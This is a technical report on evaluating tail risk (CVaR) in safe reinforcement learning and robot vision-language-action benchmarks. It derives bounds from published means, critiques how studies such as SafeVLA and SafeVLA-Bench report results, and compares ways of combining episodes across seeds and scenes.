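This weakens a theoretical argument for training on CVaR. Keswani and colleagues compare limiting the critic's CVaR to β with limiting its mean to β. They show that the true CVaR is at most β + δ/√α in the first case and (β + δ)/α, which is much higher, in the second. But the limit on the mean could be tighter, and if it is set to αβ, the second bound becomes β + δ/α. The two bounds then differ only in the factor that multiplies the critic's error δ, which at α = 0.1 is 3.2 for the CVaR limit and 10 for the mean limit.

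Tetteh and Fleming trained SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian with mean-cost targets of 25, 10 and 5, on one seed, and tested the policies against the usual budget of 25. The best tail-safe policies from SAC-Lagrangian had a return of 1,693 on HalfCheetah, with a target of 10, and 1,000 on Hopper, with a target of 5. PPO-Lagrangian with a target of 5 had a return of 1,319 and a CVaR of 0 on Hopper, but no target made it tail-safe on HalfCheetah.

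Neither target guarantees tail safety, since a mean of 5 allows a CVaR of 50 and a mean of 10 allows 100. The policies that passed had a lower CVaR than the inequality guarantees. A target of 2.5 would guarantee tail safety if the policy met it, but the study did not include one. The main difficulty is meeting the target, as PPO-Lagrangian's failure on HalfCheetah suggests. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 48 on PointGoal1 with a target of 25, so there is little reason to expect that setting a target of 2.5 would produce a mean that low there.

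When a robot can do its task without violations, a limit on mean cost is sometimes enough to produce very low costs. Keswani and colleagues report mean costs between 0.16 and 0.30 for four mean-limiting algorithms with a budget of 25, on a task where a simulated humanoid runs under a speed limit. They did not report CVaR, but its average in those evaluations can therefore have been at most 3.

The inequality also affects how to interpret WCSAC's original results. In the test with a single hazard, WCSAC trained at α = 0.1 had a CVaR of 14.3 and a mean cost of 1.4, each a tenth of SAC-Lagrangian's. Nearly all of the cost for both algorithms fell in the worst tenth of runs, so CVaR fell by the same factor as the mean. A mean-limiting algorithm that achieved a mean of 1.5 would also have met the CVaR budget of 15. Yang and colleagues did not test whether SAC-Lagrangian could reach that mean,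 or at what return.

But a mean target of αd can be stricter than necessary. If costs hardly vary between episodes, a policy with a mean cost of 20 may already keep its CVaR within the limit d, and a target of 2.5 would reduce its return unnecessarily. A direct limit on CVaR avoids this if the CVaR estimate is accurate.

### Return and the frequency of safe episodes

A robot can often avoid violations by not doing its task. WCSAC on Ant passed the tail test on every seed, with a CVaR of 4.5, but its return was −683. A reader who saw only the CVaR would count it as a success. Tetteh and Fleming therefore ask whether the tail is controllable "at held return", meaning that a family of methods includes a tail-safe policy whose return is comparable to that of a policy with a worse tail. They set no numerical tolerance because reward scales differ between tasks, so deciding whether returns are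 comparable requires judgment.

To see how hazards affect both quantities, they trained OQ-SAC on PointGoal1 with different numbers of hazards, keeping one seed and the same settings.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

With two hazards, 94% of episodes were within budget, the highest share, yet the CVaR was 116. The ten costliest of the 100 episodes cost 1,162 in total. Four of them were within budget and contributed at most 100, so the other six averaged at least 177, about seven times the budget. The return of −0.4 shows that the robot wasn't making progress in the safe episodes either. When the number of hazards rose from eight to sixteen, the share of episodes over budget fell from 66% to 37%, while CVaR more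 than doubled. An evaluator who reported only the violation rate would have judged the policy with sixteen hazards safer than the one with eight.

The run with one hazard is probably the clearest example of a useful policy whose high-cost tail is not apparent from its mean cost. Its return was high and its CVaR was 40.9, but its mean cost cannot have exceeded 26.6 and was very likely within the budget of 25.

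Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high in return. In their plots, 99.5% of OQ-SAC's Walker2d episodes were within budget, with a median return of 2,962 among them, while on PointButton1 only 7% were within budget. (The Walker2d policy in the plot must have been one of the better seeds, since the average return over all five was 1,617.)

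This explanation is close to circular. If ten or more of 100 episodes exceed the budget, the average of the ten costliest exceeds it too, so every tail-safe policy has at least 91 safe episodes. If the policy's average return is also high, those safe episodes must account for most of it. The frequency of safe, high-return episodes therefore describes success after training but cannot predict it. To predict success before training, an evaluator would need some property of the task, such as whether the robot can reach the goal without crossing a hazard.

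The study cannot identify such a property because the kind of task and the pattern of costs always vary together. At least one method controlled the tail on every locomotion task, where slowing down slightly can end a violation, but none did on any navigation task, where the robot has to find a way around obstacles. Varying the number of hazards could have separated the two, but no setting was tail-safe, even with a single hazard. All the policies also received compact sensor readings and a single cost signal, so the results don't show how the tail behaves when a robot has to recognize hazards in camera images.

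## What safety benchmarks for vision-language-action policies report about the tail

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy maps camera images and a language instruction directly to robot actions, so it has to recognize hazards by sight. Several simulated benchmarks test how safely such policies work. Their published results are mostly means and rates, but a mean still sets limits on the CVaR, which lies between the mean and the mean divided by α. The limits below are for α = 0.1 and, like the other figures derived from published results, are this report's own calculations.

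### Mean cost on Safety-CHORES

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) applies constrained reinforcement learning to VLA policies and introduces Safety-CHORES, a benchmark in which a mobile robot with an arm has 600 steps to find an object (ObjNav), pick one up (PickUp) or do both (Fetch) in a simulated house. The robot incurs a cost of 1 each time it violates one of five constraints, which prohibit colliding in tight corners, hitting obstacles it saw earlier but no longer sees, damaging fragile objects, knocking down precariously placed objects, and touching dangerous equipment. When a violation lasts several steps, only the last step counts. With five constraints and 600 steps, an episode can cost at most 3,000, though a real one is unlikely to come near that.

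The main baseline is FLaRe, which fine-tunes the same initial policy for task success alone. The SafeVLA policy succeeded slightly more often on all three tasks and had a much lower mean cost.

| Task (test scenes) | FLaRe, mean cost | FLaRe, possible CVaR | SafeVLA, mean cost | SafeVLA, possible CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjNav (200) | 12.4 | 12.4–123.6 | 1.9 | 1.9–18.5 |
| PickUp (171) | 7.1 | 7.1–70.8 | 0.4 | 0.4–3.7 |
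| Fetch (172) | 43.4 | 43.4–433.6 | 8.1 | 8.1–80.8 |

(Means as reported by Zhang and colleagues. The ranges apply to the tested episodes and make no allowance for sampling error.)

Zhang and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 83.58%. This is the fall in the sum of the three task means, from 62.8 to 10.3, and Fetch accounts for more than two thirds of the first sum. At α = 0.1, a lower mean guarantees a lower CVaR only if the mean fell by more than 90%, because the higher-mean policy's CVaR can be as low as its mean while the other policy's can be as high as ten times its mean. On PickUp the mean fell by 95%, so the CVaR also fell. On ObjNav and Fetch the ranges of possible CVaR overlap, so the means don't show that cost fell in the worst tenth of episodes.

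Zhang and colleagues set the training limit at 20% of FLaRe's cost to avoid an arbitrary absolute number. For ObjNav the limit is about 2.3, and the SafeVLA policy's mean cost of 1.85 meets it. The policy's CVaR almost certainly exceeds the limit, because a CVaR of 2.3 or less would require an unlikely distribution of costs. Since costs are whole numbers, the nine tenths of episodes with the lowest costs would each have a cost of at most 2. They would also have to average at least 1.8 to produce the overall mean, so at least four fifths of them would have a cost of exactly 2.

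### The long-tail claim

Zhang and colleagues also plot the distribution of episode costs. They conclude that their method eliminated episodes costing more than 10 and cut the upper bound of severity to 1/35 of FLaRe's. The 1/35 is the ratio of the worst observed costs in the two plotted distributions. They give no quantile or CVaR.

The paper doesn't state how many episodes the plot contains, but its tests of the correlation between cost and success suggest a number, because a correlation coefficient and its p-value together determine the sample size. The coefficient is −0.3946 for FLaRe, with a p-value of 1.9 × 10⁻⁸, and −0.1793 for the SafeVLA policy, with a p-value of 0.0136. If these are standard Pearson tests, both pairs imply 189 episodes, and the plot probably shows the same ones.

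The plot most likely covers ObjNav, which has 200 scenes. It probably doesn't cover Fetch alone. There are only 172 Fetch scenes, and the mean cost of 8.1 is hard to reconcile with a maximum of 10, because more than half of all episodes would have to cost at least 7. If the plot does cover ObjNav, the SafeVLA policy's CVaR in the test was at most 10, which is below the lowest value possible for FLaRe, so the tail did shrink.

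It is less certain how far this extends beyond the tested episodes. After 189 independent episodes, an evaluator can be 95% confident that at most 1.6% of new episodes will cost more than the worst so far. If episode cost is capped at 3,000, the CVaR could still be as high as about 480. The ratio of 35 is weaker evidence, because it depends on a single episode from each policy and maxima are noisy even in samples of equal size.

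The correlation between the SafeVLA policy's safety and its task success is significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. Zhang and colleagues argue from the 1% result that safety is largely independent of success, but some link probably remains. A more direct test used unfamiliar goals and instructions that made nearly every episode fail. The SafeVLA policy's mean cost was 2.20, compared with 71.68 for FLaRe and 14.63 for the initial policy. The SafeVLA policy often stopped moving when it found no way to proceed, while the other two kept colliding with things.

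The test on impossible tasks is the paper's best evidence about the tail, although it reports only means. The SafeVLA policy's mean cost was 97% lower than FLaRe's, and the two means imply that CVaR was at most 22 for SafeVLA and at least 71.7 for FLaRe. Zhang and colleagues don't report the number of episodes, so readers can't calculate a confidence bound. The test also doesn't show how often a deployed robot would receive an impossible task.

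Their cost treats all violations as equally severe. They chose this as a clear baseline because severity depends on context. For example, broken glassware in a laboratory matters more than a dropped cup at home. They leave severity weights and CVaR to future work.

### The worst moment and the worst episode

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu et al., 2026) measures severity directly. It records rollouts on two existing benchmarks, LIBERO (tabletop tasks) and RoboCasa-365 (kitchen tasks), and scores their safety afterward. Because the tasks and success criteria stay the same, success rates remain comparable with published leaderboards. The scoring covers eight kinds of violation, including contact forces of 200 N or more, moving a bystander object by 5 mm, and tilting a carried object by 15°. The limits come from safety standards, hardware specifications and similar references, so that the tested policies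 don't influence them. Each limit applies only where it makes sense, so a robot may tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

Each LIBERO policy runs for 800 episodes, 200 in each of four suites, and each RoboCasa-365 policy runs for 900. Fifteen of the 18 LIBERO policies succeed in more than 90% of episodes, yet between 18% and 28% of their episodes are unsafe. On RoboCasa-365, between 38% and 56% of successful episodes include a violation.

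These rates treat a force of 201 N and one of 500 N alike, which is why Fan and colleagues add a Violation Severity Index. Let x be the highest value that a monitored quantity φ reaches during episode e, h its limit, and s a level that counts as clearly severe. For a quantity with an upper limit, the calculation is

$$v_e=\max_{\phi}\ \min\!\Big(1,\ \frac{\max(0,\;x_{e,\phi}-h_\phi)}{s_\phi-h_\phi}\Big),\qquad \mathrm{VSI}=\frac1n\sum_{e=1}^{n}v_e .$$

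For contact force, h is 200 N and s is 400 N, so a peak of 201 N scores 0.005, 300 N scores 0.5, and 400 N or more scores 1. A collision between parts of the robot's own arm always scores 1. The scale from 0 to 1 lets Fan and colleagues combine measurements in newtons, millimeters and degrees, but they caution that equal scores do not mean equal harm.

The index scores an episode by its worst moment, so a violation's severity matters rather than how many steps it lasts. On LIBERO, excessive forces typically last one control step (a twentieth of a second), while a displaced object typically stays displaced for 42 steps. A cost that counts violating steps would therefore be 1 for a 500 N impact and 42 for an object moved only 6 mm, while the index scores the impact 1 and the displacement 0.2.

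But the index averages the worst moment of each episode over all episodes, including the safe ones, which score 0, so it can hide rare severe episodes just as mean cost does. Suppose one policy reaches 210 N in 40% of episodes and another reaches 400 N in 2%, with no other violations. Both have an index of 0.02, but the average score of the worst tenth of episodes is 0.05 for the first policy and 0.2 for the second.

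VLA-Adapter, the LIBERO policy with the best index, illustrates how much the published figures leave open. Its index is 0.104 and 18.0% of its episodes are unsafe. In 800 episodes, that is 144 unsafe ones with scores that sum to about 83. The worst tenth is 80 episodes. Their average is lowest if all 144 unsafe episodes are equally severe, in which case it is

$$\frac{0.104}{0.18}\approx 0.58 .$$

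At the other extreme, all 80 score 1 and the remaining 64 have scores that sum to about 3. The CVaR of severity is therefore between about 0.58 and 1. The peak contact forces in the worst tenth could be around 316 N, or they could all be 400 N or more.

The upper limit is 1 for every policy tested, because an index of at least 0.1 is enough to give a tenth of the episodes the maximum score, and the lowest index on either benchmark is 0.104. For every policy, the index and the unsafe rate are therefore consistent with all episodes in the worst tenth being severe.

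### Narrower limits from other published figures

Fan and colleagues also sort successful but unsafe episodes into three severity bands. On LIBERO, 7.1% of all episodes succeeded but had the maximum score. Across all 18 policies, 21.9% of episodes were unsafe and the average index was 0.139, which implies a CVaR of at least 0.63 for the pooled episodes. Including the 7.1% raises this lower limit to 0.84. The three-band plot therefore removes more than half of the uncertainty about CVaR, even though it omits failed episodes, 58% of which were unsafe across the two benchmarks.

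Their sensitivity tests, which recalculate the results with different limits, give a rough tail quantile. Contact force reached 200 N in 12.2% of LIBERO episodes. Raising the limit to 500 N reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 21.9% to 13.0%, so 8.9% of episodes were unsafe only because of forces between 200 and 500 N. That leaves at most 3.3% above 500 N. The tail quantile of peak force at α = 0.1, pooled over all policies, is therefore between 200 and 500 N.

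When fewer than 10% of episodes are unsafe, the CVaR is ten times the index. This was the case in an experiment where Fan and colleagues used the safety scores for further training. They collected 607 pairs of successful rollouts, each pair with one safe and one unsafe rollout from the same starting state, and trained the policy π0.5 to prefer the safe one. They then tested it on 200 episodes from other starting states.

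| π0.5 on one LIBERO suite | Unsafe episodes | Index | CVaR of severity, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 15.0% | 0.107 | 0.71–1 |
| After, three training seeds together | 9.2% | 0.060 | 0.60 |
| After, best training seed | 5.5% | 0.034 | 0.34 |

(First two columns of figures as reported by Fan and colleagues; CVaR is the author's own arithmetic.)

The training therefore reduced the average severity of the worst tenth in these tests, which the fall in the index alone would not have proved. The average success rate over the three seeds fell slightly, from 99.5% to 98.7%.

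Because the index clips forces at 400 N, its CVaR would be the same for a policy whose worst tenth of episodes peaks at 400 N and one whose worst tenth peaks at 4,000 N. Fan and colleagues note that the simulator calculates contact once per step, which smooths brief impacts and makes their size depend partly on the software. This gives the cap some justification, since the largest forces may be among the least reliable data.

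### ShieldVLA, VLA-Arena and other evaluations

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) argues that a limit on mean cost still allows occasional but critical violations. Its method trains a critic to estimate the worst safety margin the robot will encounter from its current state if it acts as safely as possible. Training maximizes task reward where the critic predicts that safety is achievable and maximizes the safety margin elsewhere. The critic's estimate takes the worst moment over time but averages over possible next states, so it does not target the worst episodes either.

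Tayal and Nambi's main results give the mean cost and the share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal without any violation, from 200 episodes in each of five environments. The results include no quantile, worst observed cost or CVaR. Tayal and Nambi report that the mean cost was 57% lower than SafeVLA's on average, but the figures in their table give an average reduction of 47%, or 55% for the sum of the five means. No environment has a reduction above 74%, so none reaches the 90% that would prove a lower CVaR.

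Episodes count as successes only if they have no violations, which narrows the range of possible CVaR values. In Franka-Reach, a task in which a robot arm must reach past an obstacle, the ShieldVLA policy has a mean cost of 3.5 and a success rate of 45%. At most 55% of episodes therefore have any cost, and the mean cost of those episodes is at least 3.5/0.55 = 6.4. The CVaR is between 6.4 and 35. For SafeVLA, with a mean cost of 13.4 and a success rate of 34%, the same calculation gives a CVaR between 20.3 and 134. ShieldVLA's tail is probably better on this task, but it might not be, because the ranges overlap.

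Tayal and Nambi repeat the training with three seeds and report a standard deviation of 0.74 for this mean cost. This standard deviation measures variation between trained policies, not between episodes.

VLA-Arena has 170 tasks, including five safety suites. Fan and colleagues describe its safety measure as a cost that accumulates over the episode, with constraints written into each task, and classify it as having no continuous measure of severity. If only the average cost is known, CVaR can fall anywhere in the same tenfold range as on Safety-CHORES. Fan and colleagues also describe OopsieVerse, which tracks damage to each object on a scale from 0 to 100 but converts it into a success rate that requires every object to stay above 95, so the result doesn't measure how severe the damage was.

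### What per-episode results would allow

Researchers could close most of these gaps by publishing one row of data per episode. Fan and colleagues promise to release their code and data, and their output format already includes each episode's severity score and the margin by which it met or broke every limit. Because the margins have no cap, a reader could calculate the CVaR of peak force in newtons at any α, or replace the 200 N limit with one suited to a particular workplace.

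The sample is large enough for a useful estimate. Suppose a policy's worst tenth averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the tail begins at a score of 0.5. With 800 independent episodes, the standard error of the CVaR would be about 0.04. The low ceiling of 1 also helps with guarantees. If VLA-Adapter's unsafe episodes all scored 0.58, the distribution-free 95% confidence bound would be 0.76, well below the ceiling. Safety-CHORES has only 17 to 20 episodes in the worst tenth for each task, so its estimates would be noisier. Its authors could, however, clarify which episodes the long-tail plot contains.

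Each episode's task label would matter as much as its score. On one of LIBERO-Goal's ten tasks, at least 89.5% of every policy's successful episodes were unsafe. That task supplies a tenth of the suite's episodes, so it could account for most of the worst tenth. Fan and colleagues point out that when even the best policy almost always breaks a limit, the task may require the contact or the limit may be wrong for that task. If episodes were labeled by task, a reader could calculate the CVaR with and without this one.

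Episode identifiers would also allow paired comparisons, since Fan and colleagues test most policies from the same starting states. A reader could then check whether two policies with similar indices fail in the same situations.

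## Combining tail results across training seeds and scenes

Evaluators who have the cost of every episode must still decide how to combine episodes from different training seeds and scenes. With several seeds, they can pool all the episodes and compute one CVaR, average the CVaRs of the individual seeds, report only the worst seed, or require every seed to pass. These procedures measure different things and can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data.

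Suppose five training seeds produce five policies, and each policy runs 100 episodes. Four of the policies have zero cost in every episode, and the fifth has a cost of 100 in every episode. At α = 0.1, the average of the five CVaRs is 20, which is within the budget of 25. The pooled CVaR is 100, because the worst tenth of the 500 pooled episodes is 50 episodes from the fifth policy. The worst seed's CVaR is also 100, so the set fails if every seed must be within the budget.

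### Pooling against averaging

When all seeds have equal weight, the pooled CVaR is never lower than the average of the per-seed CVaRs. This follows from the formula that expresses CVaR as a minimum over trial thresholds w. Let C_k be the episode cost of policy k, for K policies, and write

$$G_k(w)=w+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C_k-w)_+\big].$$

An episode from the pool is equally likely to come from any of the policies, so its expectation is the average of theirs. Therefore

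$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\text{pool})=\min_w\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}G_k(w)\;\ge\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\min_w G_k(w)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C_k).$$

Pooling applies one threshold to all the policies. Computing CVaR separately uses the best threshold for each policy, which can lower the total but never raise it. The two results are equal when a single threshold is best for every policy.

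The same result holds in the sample of 500. The average uses the ten costliest episodes of each policy, 50 in total, and no 50 episodes can have a higher total cost than the 50 costliest in the pool.

The gap also has an upper limit. With five seeds, the pooled CVaR is at most five times the average, and the example reaches that limit. This is because the total cost of the 50 highest-cost episodes in the pool is at most the sum of the totals for each policy's 50 highest-cost episodes, and each of those totals is at most five times the total for that policy's ten highest-cost episodes. With three seeds, the pooled CVaR is at most three times the average.

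Tetteh and Fleming average CVaR across seeds, but they call a method safe only if every seed passes. In their locomotion results, PPO-Lagrangian's average CVaR was within budget on both Hopper (18) and Ant (15), yet at least one of the three seeds failed on each task. The averages and published standard deviations imply that the worst Hopper seed had a CVaR between about 41 and 45, while the worst Ant seed was only narrowly over budget, with a CVaR of at most about 27. The pooled CVaR on Hopper must therefore have been between about 18 and 45, so these figures don't show whether the pool was within budget.

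The pooled CVaR can exceed the budget even when every seed passes. In the earlier corridor and hall example, the CVaR was 25 in each but 36.25 over both, and two policies with those cost distributions would give the same result. Conversely, if one policy in twenty has a cost of 40 in every episode and the others have zero cost, the pooled CVaR is 20, which is within budget even though one policy is unsafe.

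### Judging a training method or a single policy

The pooled CVaR describes an episode from a randomly chosen training run. It suits users who will run many separately trained policies and bear the total cost, such as a company with a large fleet. The average of per-seed CVaRs is the tail cost to expect from one training run. It can help compare methods, but four harmless policies can offset a dangerous one in the average.

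For an engineer who deploys a single policy, only that policy's episodes matter. If it is the fifth policy in the example, every episode will have a cost of 100. Running more rollouts of the chosen policy improves its estimate, while adding training seeds does not. If the engineer chose the policy because it scored best among several, the estimate also needs fresh rollouts or a correction for the selection.

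Requiring every seed to pass tests whether a method reliably produces safe policies, but the rule becomes stricter as seeds are added. If a tenth of training runs produce an unsafe policy and the evaluation classifies every policy correctly, the method passes 73% of the time with three seeds, 59% with five and 35% with ten. OQ-SAC's Walker2d policies passed on four of five seeds. If only three of those five had been chosen at random, there would have been a 40% chance that all three passed. Reporting the worst seed has the same problem, because the maximum tends to rise as seeds are added.

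A better summary for a training method is the number of seeds that passed out of the number trained, with a bound from the binomial formula used for violations. At 95% confidence, the true share of unsafe training runs could be as high as 63% after three passes in three, and 45% after five in five. Showing that it is at most 10% takes 29 seeds without a failure. These bounds assume that each seed's verdict is correct, which requires enough rollouts per seed.

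With too few rollouts, the every-seed rule often rejects good methods. Suppose each of the five policies has an episode cost of 1,000 in 0.2% of episodes and zero in the rest. Each has a true CVaR of 20 and is tail-safe. In 63% of evaluations with 100 episodes per policy, at least one policy has a costly episode, which raises its estimated CVaR to 100 or more. Pooling the 500 episodes gives a passing estimate 74% of the time. The pooled episodes are the better sample if the policies are alike, but an evaluator cannot assume that they are.

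### Averages over small batches

The inequality between pooling and averaging also applies when the groups are batches from the same policy. For example, *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022), a paper on reinforcement learning from fixed datasets, runs 20 episodes of its randomized MuJoCo tasks at each of the last ten training iterations and averages the worst two to estimate CVaR. It then averages these estimates over the ten iterations and five seeds, so the final figure draws on 1,000 episodes even though each CVaR estimate uses only two.

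CVaR estimates from small samples are too low on average, and averaging more of them doesn't remove this bias. For the example policies, the expected results at α = 0.1 are:

| | True CVaR | Worst 2 of 20 | Worst 20 of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A (100 in 10% of episodes) | 100 | 74 | 92 |
| Policy B (200 in 5%) | 100 | 91 | 100 |
| Policy C (1,000 in 1%) | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Policy D (exponential, mean 10) | 33.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 |

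(Author's own arithmetic.)

Batching again lowers Policy A's estimate the most, because its tail begins exactly where the cost jumps. The estimates from fifty batches of 20 episodes average 74, with a standard error of about 5, and with thousands more batches the average would still converge on 74. Pooling the same 1,000 episodes gives an estimate that averages 96.

*One Risk to Rule Them All* measures returns, so its tail is the lowest returns, and the bias makes the worst tenth look better than it is. One reason to keep the batches separate is that each comes from a slightly different policy. Running more episodes at each iteration avoids the bias without mixing policies. The paper does this for its two other tasks, HIV treatment and currency exchange, where it averages the worst 20 of 200 episodes.

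### Episodes, scene averages and the worst scene

For one policy tested in many scenes, an evaluator can take CVaR over all episodes, average the scenes' CVaRs, take CVaR over the scenes' mean costs, or report the worst scene. The table compares three policies, each with a mean cost of 10, in 20 equally likely scenes.

| Pattern of costs | CVaR over episodes | Average of per-scene CVaRs | CVaR over scene averages | Worst scene's mean |
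|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in a tenth of episodes in every scene | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 in every episode in two scenes | 100 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 in every episode in one scene | 100 | 10 | 100 | 200 |

(α = 0.1; author's own arithmetic.)

CVaR over scene averages cannot exceed CVaR over episodes, because averaging within a scene offsets high-cost episodes with low-cost ones. When the scene-level CVaR is much lower, as for the policy in the top row, most of the tail comes from random variation between episodes of the same scene. When the two are close, the high costs are concentrated in particular scenes, and an engineer can look for what those scenes have in common.

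Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, makes a similar distinction between uncertainty about the environment and the randomness of each run. The usual robust approach chooses the policy with the best expected result in the worst plausible environment. Rigter points out that this does not account for the risk of a bad outcome in any single run, and calls it natural when the policy will run so often that the fluctuations average out. But when an accident causes irreversible harm, good results in other runs do little to make up for it. Rigter instead proposes CVaR of the return over both sources of uncertainty, which corresponds here to CVaR over all episodes.

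Some current work uses scene averages. Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, define a task's risk as the policy's expected loss on it and report CVaR across tasks, averaged over ten training runs. On Lunar Lander, where engine strength varies between tasks, the return in the worst tenth of tasks was 265.8 with their method and 185.5 with ordinary training. This shows better performance under difficult engine settings, but a rare crash under a favorable setting would hardly affect the result. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) gives each real object one score, the average over trials from five starting conditions. These averages suit its purpose of estimating mean performance, but they don't show which trials were worst.

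The worst scene matters most when a robot stays in one place. If each of the 20 scenes is a customer's home, the owner of the dangerous home gains nothing from the other 19 being safe. CVaR over episodes is a better measure for a robot that moves among all the scenes.

Scene weights also affect the result. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of robot-control agents built on GPT-6, describes a task's score on a single layout as "spiky" and repeats the tasks whose scores vary most. Its reduced test has 42 tasks and 111 episodes, which works out to four episodes for each of 23 tasks and one for each of the other 19. The overall score varied less than with three episodes for every task, or 126 episodes. The reduction is worthwhile, but the repeated tasks are only 55% of the tasks and supply 83% of the episodes. An evaluator who pooled the episodes without reweighting them could get a tail made up mostly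 of episodes from the repeated tasks.

Equal weighting still requires choosing what to weight equally. *RoboRecover* (2026), a benchmark of how well robots recover from mistakes, reports one average that weights all scenarios equally and another that weights nine groups of scenarios equally. Estimates of tail risk in deployment should weight each kind of scene by how often the robot will encounter it, if that frequency is known.

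### Noise in the worst scene

The worst scene in a test may be no more dangerous than the rest. Suppose that a policy has a true violation rate of 10% in each of 20 scenes, and the evaluator runs 20 episodes in each. A given scene has five or more violations, an observed rate of at least 25%, with probability 4.3%. The probability that at least one scene does is

$$1-(1-0.043)^{20}\approx 59\% .$$

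On average, the worst scene shows a violation rate of 24%. There is a 93% chance that at least one scene has no violations, so a table of results could easily range from 0% to 25% even when the scenes are identical.

To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% across all 20 scenes, the evaluator would have to ignore any scene with fewer than seven violations in 20 episodes, an observed rate of 35%. The test would still miss a scene with a true rate of 40% a quarter of the time. A more practical approach is to use the first test to find the scenes that look worst, then run fresh episodes in them and report only the new results. Because the new outcomes played no part in selecting the scenes, they give an unbiased estimate of each selected scene's violation rate.

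### Dependent rollouts

Repeated rollouts in one scene share its layout and objects, so they carry less information than the same number in different scenes. Let ρ be the correlation between the costs of two episodes in the same scene, and σ² the variance of episode cost. The variance of the sum of m episodes in one scene has m terms of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², which add up to

$$m\sigma^2\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

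If all m episodes were independent, the bracket would equal 1. The quantity in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of a mean or rate. Dividing the number of rollouts n by it gives the equivalent number of independent rollouts:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With 400 rollouts in 20 scenes, m is 20. At ρ = 0.3 the design effect is 6.7, so the 400 rollouts give about as much information as 60 independent ones. Adding rollouts in the same 20 scenes helps very little, since the equivalent number of independent rollouts can never exceed 20/0.3, or about 67. Spreading the original 400 over 100 scenes, with four in each, raises the equivalent number to 211.

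For CVaR, the ρ in this calculation should be the correlation of max(C, q_α), because most of the error in a large-sample estimate comes from the average of that quantity. This correlation may differ considerably from that of ordinary costs. For example, a robot's serious accidents might all occur beside one staircase even if its routine bumps occur at random everywhere.

The correlation ρ is hardest to estimate when a policy looks safest. If 400 rollouts in 20 scenes produce no violations, the outcomes are identical and give no information about ρ. If the rollouts were independent, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 0.75%. Using the equivalent sample of 60 gives an approximate bound of 5%. An evaluator who makes no assumption about ρ can use one rollout from each randomly chosen scene, which gives a valid bound of 13.9%.

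When ρ = 1, repeated episodes add no information. A deterministic policy in a deterministic simulator produces the same episode every time it starts from the same state, so 100 runs from that state provide one observation. Tetteh and Fleming used a different layout for each of a policy's episodes, but every policy faced the same 100 resets. Pooling three training seeds therefore gives 300 episodes but only 100 starting conditions.

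*Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), a study of how policies encode robot actions, uses the 50 fixed starting states that LIBERO provides for each task and computes confidence intervals with an ordinary bootstrap over the outcomes. The policy always picks its most probable action token, so if the simulator is also deterministic, the result for those 50 states has no sampling error. In that case, the interval is meaningful only for inference about other, similar starting states.

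Repeating scenes can also produce misleading results in tests that stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela et al., 2026) proposes one such test, N-SCORE, which compares two policies' mean scores on a scale from 0 to 1. After each pair of trials, the evaluator multiplies an evidence score by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' scores and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1. At a 5% error limit, the evaluator concludes that the new policy is better once the evidence score reaches 20. The error guarantee assumes that trials are independent. If the evaluator sets ξ = 1 and repeats a scene in which the new policy wins by 0.5 each time, the evidence score reaches 25.6 (1.5⁸) after eight pairs of trials, even though they cover only one scene.

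In reset-free evaluation, attempts depend on earlier ones because each starts with the scene as the last one left it. *HolidayFactory 1.0* calculates that a robot with a 95% success rate completes 20 jobs in a row only 36% of the time if the jobs are independent. When the scene persists, one dropped part can obstruct every later job, so failures may cluster and the tail of cost per shift may be much heavier than the failure rate per job suggests. The benchmark's developers have not yet compared policies on it, so nobody knows how many runs a reliable comparison would need.

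Physical tests face the same limit. *ScaleEvals* (2026) compares five general-purpose policies in four setups, using acrylic barriers to keep objects within the robot's reach so that it can continue without a reset. The study relies on many samples per policy to offset variation in the background. More attempts reduce the noise within a setup, but if ρ between attempts in the same setup were 0.3, four setups could never give more information than about 13 independent attempts.

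### Resampling whole clusters

A cluster bootstrap accounts for dependence between episodes by resampling whole scenes or seeds, with all their episodes, instead of single episodes. *RoboRecover* does this with 10,000 draws over 183 clusters of related trajectories for its 200 test scenarios on one platform.

In the five-policy example, the interval depends on whether the bootstrap resamples episodes or policies. An ordinary bootstrap draws 500 episodes from the pool, and about 100 of them come from the costly policy. The worst 50 almost always cost 100 each, so the interval for pooled CVaR runs from 100 to 100. A cluster bootstrap draws five policies instead. It misses the costly one with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, in which case the CVaR is 0. Otherwise the CVaR is 100. The 95% interval therefore runs from 0 to 100, which fairly reflects how little five training runs reveal about the method.

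The cluster bootstrap is unreliable with few clusters. Three seeds allow only ten different resamples, and five allow 126, however many draws are taken. If all five policies in the example had been harmless, the interval would run from 0 to 0, although almost half of the method's training runs could still produce a dangerous policy. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026), a benchmark from outside robotics, likewise warns that narrow intervals based on five datasets show that the datasets gave similar results and do not imply a large effective sample. *HolidayFactory 1.0* notes that formulas for cluster-robust uncertainty are also unreliable with few runs.

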